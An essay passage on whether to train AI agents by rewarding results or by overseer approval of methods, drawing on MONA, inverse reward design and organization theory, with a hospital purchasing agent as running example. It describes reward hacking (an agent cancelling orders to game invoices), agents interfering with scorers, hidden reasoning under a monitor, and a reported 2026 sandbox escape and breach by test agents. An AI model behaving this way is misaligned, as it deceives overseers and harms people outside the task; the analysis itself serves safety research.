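In the example, nine out of ten novel strategies are good, and the strict restriction loses 6 points a month on each good one. The loss grows as agents improve. If a novel strategy saved 40 points instead of 16, the break-even chance of harm would rise from 6% to 30%, so the hospital would have to think harm much more likely to justify staying with quotes. The overseer's scores also have to teach the agent its ordinary work, so weak approval can lose more than ruling out novel strategies does. Heath thinks the main engineering problem is now to build learned approval with enough foresight for this, without bringing back reward hacking.

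The restriction also keeps the overseer from learning about novel strategies. If the hospital never tries one, it will face the same decision next year with the same estimate of a 10% chance of harm. Buyers learned the usual effects of today's familiar methods by using them when they were new.

Small trials are a remedy. Suppose the hospital uses the novel strategy for a twentieth of its orders for one month. On average it loses 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 points. If the trial showed for certain whether the strategy was harmful, the hospital could use a harmless strategy for all of the next year and gain 72 points. Since nine strategies in ten are harmless, the average gain would be about 65 points.

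Trials are seldom so conclusive. Let $d$ be the chance that a harmful strategy does visible harm during the trial. If the trial goes well, the chance that the strategy is harmful anyway is

$$\frac{0.1\,(1-d)}{1 - 0.1d}$$

This falls below the 6% break-even point when $d$ is more than about 0.43. A fortnight's trial of cheaper gloves on one ward easily meets this condition, but a month of cancelled orders does not, because the lost place in the queue matters only when a factory closes. The low rating might also outlast the trial, and the trial would then be small but not reversible.

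Farquhar and colleagues list the conditions patching needs to work, and a trial needs much the same ones. Someone has to notice the bad behavior, and the developers must be able to fix it without breaking the agent, and to switch the agent off and replace it, all before serious damage occurs. Farquhar and colleagues think these conditions usually hold for current systems but may not hold for later ones. They also consider it sensible to rule out irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting a file, but say this is hard in open-ended work because there are usually many ways to bring about the same result.

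The hospital also has to limit how many strategies it tries. If it ran a hundred trials, each with a 90% chance of exposing a harmful strategy, and then adopted the strategy that saved the most, its risk would be back at 63%. Trials are a slow form of optimizing for results, and they stay safe largely because people run only a few and watch for effects other than savings.

### Caution built into the agent

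Approval puts the caution in the overseer's scores, but it can also be built into the agent. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a written reward as evidence about what the designer wants rather than a definition of it. They assume that designers tend to choose rewards that lead to good behavior in the situations they had in mind. When a robot meets a situation the designer never considered, the written reward is weak evidence of what the designer wants there.

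In the main example of "Inverse Reward Design", a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She expects only dirt, grass and targets, so she writes a reward for those and doesn't think about lava. A robot that took the reward literally would drive straight through lava. A robot that uses inverse reward design takes into account that the reward was written for situations without lava. In those situations, a reward that punished lava heavily would have produced exactly the same behavior, so the robot has to treat that reward as equally likely to be what the designer meant.

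The formal version describes each possible reward by a list of weights $w$ on the features of a route, such as how much of it crosses grass. If $w^*$ is what the designer really wants and $\tilde{w}$ is what she wrote, the probability that she wrote it is

$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\right]\right)$$

Here $\xi$ is the route the robot would take in the expected situation if it followed $\tilde{w}$, $\phi(\xi)$ lists the features of that route, and $\beta$ represents how good the designer is at writing rewards. The robot then infers which $w^*$ are likely. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states the assumption that the designer knows the true reward implicitly. The head of purchasing fits this description fairly well, since she would have objected to losing her place in the queue if asked.

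Uncertainty about the reward does not make a robot cautious by itself. If it maximizes expected reward, it behaves exactly as if it were certain that the average of all the possible rewards was the right one. A purchasing agent that gave the harm a 3% chance would value the novel strategy at 13 points and adopt it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot draw a sample of possible rewards and choose the route that does best under the worst of them:

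$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\, \min_{w \in \{w_i\}} w^\top \phi(\xi)$$

By this rule the purchasing agent would stay with quotes if even one sampled reward included the harm. If each sample has a 3% chance of including it, that happens about 95% of the time with 100 samples but only 46% with 20, so the agent's caution depends partly on the number of samples. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes other versions, including one that guards against the worst case in each state separately. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that version substantially more robust, probably because no single sampled reward then has to contain the worst case for every kind of terrain at once.

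A worst case also needs a baseline. The best one they tried was the average behavior in the training situation, which gives the robot a default much like a familiar method. In their tests on small grid maps, this robot avoided lava far more often than one that took the reward literally, even when nobody had told it that lava was a separate kind of terrain and it had to work from raw sensor readings. Both robots did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. For the literal robot, there was a fair chance that the classifier had mistaken at least one lava square for a target. For the cautious robot, the sorting made it harder to infer from the raw readings what the reward favored and where it was uncertain. A purchasing agent could have similar trouble if the hospital's records filed cancellations under "amended orders".

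This kind of caution and approval would rule out different strategies. Inverse reward design makes an agent cautious in situations for which nobody tested the specification, whether or not a person could understand them. It would probably allow AlphaGo's Move 37, because the rules of Go were tested on Go, and it might avoid the shared glove warehouse, which the head of purchasing understands. Approval would allow the warehouse but probably not Move 37. Inverse reward design has an advantage in catching the cancellation scheme, because nobody needs to judge the scheme. The agent only needs to record cancellations as a feature and be told that there were hardly any when the specification was written.

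The robot's caution has a similar drawback, because it also leads the robot to avoid good surprises. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of "a giant pot of gold" and expect the robot will have to ask the designer follow-up questions. The overseer then has to judge an unfamiliar proposal after all. They also assume the designer's mistakes follow a fairly simple pattern and leave systematic errors to later work.

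### When rewarding methods costs nothing

Rewarding methods does not always involve a sacrifice. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, give an exact condition for when an agent that maximizes rewards for its steps also gets the best final result. After any history $h$ of actions and observations, let $A_S(h)$ be the actions with the highest total step reward from then on, and $A_{\text{out}}(h)$ the actions that lead to the best outcome. Every agent that maximizes the step rewards gets the best outcome if and only if

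$$A_S(h) \subseteq A_{\text{out}}(h) \quad \text{for every } h$$

The scores can be wrong as long as the best action scores highest. Suppose asking for quotes is worth 10 points and the shared warehouse 16. If the head of purchasing scores them 2 and 3, the agent still chooses the warehouse, and the hospital loses nothing. If she gives both 12, the choice depends on the agent's habits, as it would have with the trivial programming tests. Wu and colleagues also prove that the best action still scores highest if every error is smaller than half the gap in value between the best action and the next best. Here the gap is 6, so she can misjudge each plan by anything less than 3 points.

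They tested the condition on a task in which a model must identify a hidden target and can first consult tools that return uncertain evidence, each at a cost. A model trained only on the final result learned a plan close to the best possible one. When a hand-written checker instead rewarded each step for its immediate progress, the model learned to look only one step ahead. The researchers then gradually raised the weight given to later progress in each step's reward from 0 to 1. The trained models moved from the short-sighted strategy to the best one at weights between 0.5 and 0.7, and the condition began to hold in every test situation at a weight between 0.9 and 0.95.

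So under MONA, an overseer who scored each order by how much it helps today could cost the hospital a great deal. Wu and colleagues used small tasks, and they say their results do not show what happens with learned checkers or arbitrary errors.

Their paper also describes a way of rewarding steps that is guaranteed not to change the ranking of actions. The designer chooses any estimate $\Phi$ of how promising a situation is and rewards each step for the change in that estimate, on top of the outcome reward. Over a whole episode these changes cancel out, except for the starting value, which is the same whatever the agent does.

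For the hospital, however, the outcome in this condition could mean either the invoices or what the head of purchasing really wants, and the two disagree about the cancellation scheme. Measured by the invoices, cancelling beats quotes by 16 to 10. Measured by her real goal, quotes beat cancelling by 10 to −84. Her approval protects the hospital only where it departs from the invoices' ranking, and makes it worse off only where it departs from the ranking of her real goal. Rewarding changes in $\Phi$ keeps the invoices' ranking everywhere, so it loses nothing as measured by the invoices, and the agent goes on cancelling orders.

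## When to judge by methods and when by results

Whether approval protects the hospital or only holds it back depends on which gives the better ranking of plans, the head of purchasing's judgment or the invoices. Managers had to choose between judging by methods and judging by results long before anyone trained an AI agent, and organization theorists worked out how the right choice varies with the kind of work.

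### Two questions about a job

In *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms*, the organization theorist Ouchi (1979) started from a puzzle at a parts distributor. Its purchasing department had 22 employees, who bought about 100,000 different items a year from about 3,000 manufacturers. The warehouse needed about 1,400 employees, some 150 of them managers, to store and ship the items, even though judging the price and quality of 100,000 items sounds harder than packing them.

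Ouchi argued that the buyers could rely on results. A buyer asked three or four manufacturers for a price and never had to find out whether their factories were well run, because a badly run one would tend to lose to a lower bid. The buyers' supervisor mostly had to check that the buyers had kept costs down. In the warehouse nobody could put a price on each task, so foremen watched people work and corrected them.

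Even so, buyers in the purchasing department considered what they knew of a supplier's honesty and past performance as well as price, and the supervisor strictly reminded them never to accept gifts. The ban on gifts is a rule about methods, and it guards against a harm that may not show in the price. A hospital could similarly reward its agent for low bills and forbid a few known abuses, but nobody would have thought to forbid cancellations.

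Ouchi reduced the choice to two questions. How well do managers understand the process that produces the results, and how well can they measure the results? He gave an example for each combination of answers:

| | Managers understand the process | Managers do not understand the process |
|---|---|---|
| **They can measure results** | Apollo moon programme: supervise the process, the results or both | Fashion boutique: measure results |
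| **They cannot measure results** | Tin-can plant: supervise the process | Research laboratory: choose people carefully and trust them |

In the tin-can plant, a manager who sees every worker and machine do the right thing knows, without inspecting the cans, that they are good. Nobody can write rules for choosing dresses that will sell, but the boutique's owner can measure markdowns, stock turnover and profit.

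Eisenhardt (1985), in *Control*, tested a version of this on 54 small shops in a shopping centre near San Francisco. She compared shops that paid salespeople a salary or hourly wage with shops that paid them partly by commission. The best predictor of the kind of pay was how routine the selling was. Shops where customers mostly served themselves tended to pay salaries, and shops where salespeople spent a long time with each customer tended to pay commission. Together with three weaker factors, it predicted pay correctly in 83% of the shops, against 61% for guessing "salary" every time. The study shows how shops paid, which is not necessarily what worked best.

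Eisenhardt also pointed out that managers can buy information about behavior, for instance by adding budgeting systems or layers of supervision. An overseer can do the same with AI tools or longer reviews, so she can evaluate more if she spends more. Another part of Eisenhardt's account does not apply to AI. People on commission want higher pay for bearing the risk of a bad season, which is a reason to prefer salaries in an uncertain business. An AI agent needs no such compensation, so rewarding its outcomes avoids this cost.

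For an AI agent, both questions have to be stricter. Invoices measure spending accurately, but the overseer also needs to know whether her measurements cover everything she cares about and whether the agent can alter them. She has to understand a method's side effects as well as its purpose, since doctors knew what the heart drugs were for but did not foresee their side effects.

Most jobs fall between Ouchi's cases, because managers can measure part of the result. Holmström and Milgrom analysed such jobs in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). In their model, a worker has several tasks, or one task with several dimensions. If pay depends on the measurable part, the worker neglects the rest. Prendergast (1999) gives the example of a baseball player with a bonus for home runs, who will try to hit them even when the situation calls for something else.

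Holmström and Milgrom say their model also helps to explain how organizations divide tasks among jobs, which suggests a remedy besides weakening the incentive. The hospital could have one agent collect quotes for a fixed shopping list and reward it for low prices. A second agent would choose the distributors and decide when to order, and the head of purchasing would reward it with approval. The division works only if the first agent cannot place or cancel orders.

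### Measurable results, obscure methods

The argument from foresight fails where the results cover everything that matters and people do not understand the methods. Requiring approval of the methods would then keep the agent from using its best strategies, such as Move 37, without preventing any harm. Few activities outside games are like this, but mathematics comes close when a computer checks the proofs. In Lean, a programming language for this purpose, the author writes out each step formally and the computer checks that the conclusion follows, no matter how strange the proof is or how anyone found it.

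On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model attempted roughly 4,000 problems and that the manuscripts form 372 families of related results. About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026).

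A reader who accepts the formal statement of a problem does not have to judge the argument for a result that Lean has checked. As far as correctness goes, a developer could safely reward a model for producing more of these results. A fallible reviewer does worst when the model searches through thousands of problems, as with the hundred purchasing plans, but the Lean check does not get less reliable as the search widens.

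For the other results, somebody has to read the proof and find the mistakes. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others, which left 719. A Lean check should catch a sign error before publication. If OpenAI trained a model on readers' approval of such papers, the model would be rewarded for any way of writing that made errors harder to spot, much as programs got past the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study.

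Human graders are also scarce. The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who said in June 2025 of grading long proofs for training, "You can't hire enough humans to grade those." A month later OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, and said it had not trained the model specifically for the contest. Training the model apparently did not require experts to approve every step, though OpenAI revealed little about what it had done instead.

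Outsiders can hardly judge the 722 manuscripts by the process that produced them. OpenAI released summaries of the model's reasoning for ten families, but International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company did not publish the prompts. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that an advisory group of mathematicians had asked AI companies to disclose their prompts.

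A formal check does not establish that a result is new or important, as Techno-Science points out. Somebody also has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) reports that the advisory group insists machine-made arguments do not remove the need for human understanding. Rewarding a model only for proofs that Lean accepts does not encourage readable proofs. This is an omitted effect, but a mild one, because an unreadable proof does no harm before someone explains it.

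### Understood methods, late results

Ought gives literature review as a task where a good process is the main reason to trust the answer. Suppose a woman wants to know whether iron supplements will help her. Even if she takes them, she may never find out, because people feel better or worse for many reasons. But she can judge how a reviewer reached an answer. In Ought's sketch, the reviewer first specifies the kind of iron and the benefits in question, then searches for studies. The reviewer keeps only randomised trials, or combined analyses of such trials, whose subjects resembled her and whose risk of bias is acceptable, and then combines them. If no studies qualify, the reviewer relaxes the question and searches again.

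Ought calls this far from a great process, but it would have helped with the heart drugs. The first question on the list is whether a study addresses what the patient wants to know. The heart patient wanted to know whether she would live longer, not whether her extra heartbeats would stop.

The argument for approval is strongest in work like this, partly because the overseer gives up almost nothing by using it. If nobody can measure the real result, a developer can't reward it. The developer could reward a quick substitute, such as how satisfied readers feel, but that kind of reward taught the shopping assistant to lie about televisions.

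Ought puts long-range policy and forecasts over several decades in the same group. Outcome data is just as scarce there, but people understand the process less well. By Kahneman and Klein's conditions, an adviser who seldom learns how her recommendations turned out has little chance to develop good judgement, so her approval may reward whatever is customary among advisers.

Reading an AI's reasoning only partly makes up for this. CeSIA's *Process Oversight*, a chapter on AI safety methods, describes John Wentworth's argument that an overseer who checks a model's reasoning sees only what the model considered. People have driven species to extinction by clearing land without thinking about the species at all. An overseer reading an honest record of their plans would have found nothing to object to unless she thought of the species herself.

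Ought proposes breaking long tasks into short ones that make sense on their own. For a policy on flood defences, a hydrologist could check the rainfall estimates and an engineer the cost of the walls. Somebody still has to judge whether the list of subtasks is complete, and it would leave out the animals if nobody had thought of them.

Ought has another reason for wanting to reward good reasoning. Training on results works best where results come quickly, so AI may become very good at keeping people watching videos, persuading them in short conversations or designing toxic molecules, but remain poor at predicting the effects of a policy in thirty years. This would be a problem even if outcome specifications left nothing out.

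### When both are possible, and when neither is

Apollo engineers could specify every step of the journey, and the result was unambiguous, since the capsule either returned or did not. Ouchi says that managers in this position can choose whichever kind of control is cheaper. But a failure would have been too serious to risk, so hundreds of ground controllers monitored every step. If they had measured only the result, they would have learned of a disaster after it had happened.

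Organization researchers disagree about whether measuring output and supervising behavior substitute for each other. In *Organizational Control*, a study of five levels of hierarchy, Ouchi and Maguire found that they do not. Managers measured output when they needed evidence of performance, and supervised behavior when they knew how to do the work. Eisenhardt found that the two did substitute for each other in the shops she studied. Commissions were expensive for small chains to administer, so they watched their staff more closely instead.

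An overseer who can judge by both methods and results should do so, because they catch different faults. CeSIA reports that models learn to solve mathematical problems significantly better when people score each step than when they score only the answer. A wrong answer does not show which step failed, but it can reveal a mistake that someone checking every step missed. If the overseer suspects that her measurements leave something out, she should use results to decide whether to keep an agent running, but not to score the actions that produced them. Otherwise the schemes that Farquhar and colleagues saw with the frozen copy can return.

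A research laboratory can't control its work by judging either methods or results. Ouchi writes that nobody can define rules that lead to discoveries, and that people may take ten, twenty or even fifty years to appreciate one. He expects rewarding whatever is measurable to encourage a narrow range of bad habits. Laboratories therefore hire people whose long training has taught them to care about the right things, and reinforce those values through seminars and publication.

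An overseer cannot yet rely on an AI agent in this way, because it is uncertain whether training gave the agent the right values. When she can judge neither the agent's plan nor its effects, the argument offers her no method to reward. It implies only that she should not let the agent act until she can judge one of them. The cancellation scheme was such a case, since she did not understand it and nothing measured the hospital's place in the queue.

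That advice has a smaller downside if the agent may propose things without doing them. Researchers can read a hundred strange hypotheses and test two. But Ouchi's fifty years weaken the case for Lindner's optimism about judging research proposals, since a supervisor who calls an idea excellent has rarely seen how such ideas turn out. A supervisor can probably tell whether an experiment would answer its question, but not whether the answer will matter.

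### Chips and fire doors

Judging a method can take far more expertise than measuring a result. CeSIA gives the example of computer chip design, which it takes from Uesato and colleagues. A developer can easily measure a chip's power use and area, but would need people with detailed knowledge of chip design to judge the layout process.

Some observers therefore understand a process better than others. *The Management of Complex Tasks in Organizations* makes a similar point about projects to develop information systems, where knowledge of the task is a key factor in the type of control.

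Outcome reward makes sense for most of a chip's design, because engineers can simulate and test a design thoroughly before manufacturing it. But a flaw that lets one program read another's data does not show up in measurements of power and area, and it might stay hidden for years. By the same break-even calculation, an expert review that costs $200,000 and reliably catches a flaw that would cost $50 million pays for itself once the chance of the flaw exceeds 0.4%. A company could reasonably require expert approval for the parts that handle private data and judge the rest by measurement.

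Regulators face a similar choice when they write standards. A design standard prescribes how to make something, and a performance standard prescribes what it must achieve. A design standard for fire doors might require solid oak of a certain thickness, while a performance standard might require any door to hold back a fire for thirty minutes in a test furnace.

An inspector can enforce the design standard with a ruler, and the standard draws on long experience with oak, but it bans a thinner door made of a better material. The performance standard allows the better door, but if the test does not measure smoke, it also allows a door that holds back flames but gives off poisonous smoke. Manufacturers who compete on price will look for the cheapest door that passes, just as the purchasing agent looked for the cheapest month.

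For AI, a design standard might require developers to use approval and a short optimization horizon for any agent that can place orders or send messages. A performance standard might set a maximum rate of cheating in tests. That standard would be hard to apply when the model can cheat on the test, as METR's three very different estimates for one model show. But a design standard seems premature because it would commit the industry to a method that has worked only in small experiments.

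### The objection from management

No good manager approves an able employee's work one step at a time. Byrnes has said that this kind of supervision is much stranger than ordinary management, and that he knows of no manager and employee who work this way. Ouchi explains why people avoid close supervision. Explicit monitoring offends their sense of autonomy, so they do only what the rules require and then need even closer monitoring.

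One reply is that organizations already accept a large loss of this kind. A supervisor who insists on understanding everything gives up a great deal if the person she supervises is quicker than she is. A hospital still does not let a brilliant surgeon try a new operation on her own authority, and a bank limits how much its best trader can stake. Organizations may well lose much of what their most capable people could achieve by having such rules, but they often decide that the alternative is worse.

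This reply shows that the tradeoff is not absurd, but the comparison with employees has limits. A hospital restricts its surgeons in a few matters and trusts them with the rest because their long schooling trains their values as well as their skills, as Ouchi says of doctors and nurses. An overseer has less reason to trust an AI agent, so the comparison supports restricting the agent more than the surgeon. Resentment also matters less with an agent, because training changes its behavior directly, without depending on its goodwill.

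The steps do not have to be tiny. Lindner told Filan that a developer should choose the longest step in which the agent could not cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people could not recover from. The developer might let an agent work for an hour and judge whether it is tackling the problem well, instead of letting it work for a day and scoring the result. Many managers treat new colleagues similarly. Lindner added that RLHF, as developers usually practise it, is already close to this approach, because it trains a chatbot on one response at a time.

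Competition is a more serious problem. Ought wrote in 2022 that computer vision and language processing both began with systems made of structured, understandable parts, and that systems trained as a whole on results later replaced them. Nobody knew how to make the structured systems competitive on standard benchmarks. A bank can limit its traders partly because other banks do the same, but an AI developer who restricts an agent has no assurance that rivals will do so too.

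### The advice of January 2025 and the incidents of 2026

Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on current systems because agents were still too weak and people used them in relatively low-stakes ways. They expected this advice to change once developers could no longer trust their ratings of a system, because the system's own actions might have corrupted those ratings. They also listed signs that patching would stop working: agents copying themselves, spreading too widely for anyone to correct them, or actively resisting correction.

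Their loan experiment led to one piece of advice that applied immediately. They warned developers not to combine a monitor's score with full-horizon training unless the developers could tolerate hidden reasoning.

Lindner was somewhat more positive in June 2025. He told Filan it was "totally plausible" that MONA would improve performance in the near term, because in his team's environments the MONA agents did the real task better than the ordinary ones. He had also noticed in some experiments that approval helped agents find good first steps, so they needed less data.

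The clearest change since then came in July 2026. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents under test broke out of their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and breached Hugging Face's systems. An agent that can do this is not too weak to matter, and the stakes were not low even though the developers were only running a test.

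The condition about contaminated ratings also looks close to being met. The agents' actions interfered with the process meant to evaluate them, both in the attack, which METR traced mainly to efforts to understand an automated scorer, and in METR's own tests of GPT-5.6 Sol.

The evidence on detection is more mixed. Investigators worked out what the agents had done to Hugging Face only after the breach, but the damage was far from catastrophic, which fits the expectation that people could still notice and repair such behavior in time. We cannot tell from known incidents how many others people have missed. Breaking out of a sandbox is also different from copying oneself or resisting correction, which are the signs that patching will stop working.

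Farquhar and colleagues made an exception for cases where even rare disguised failures are intolerable, and a developer whose agents can reach other companies' computers arguably falls under it. The January 2025 advice now looks out of date for such agents, though it still seems right for an agent that writes proofs for Lean to check.

However, MONA might not have prevented the July breach. The agents were being tested at the time, so MONA could only have helped by changing what they had learned in earlier training. The investigation did not establish that outcome reward had taught them to attack a scorer. A developer who adopted MONA today to prevent such breaches would be relying mainly on evidence from two tasks with two steps each and a game played on sixteen squares.
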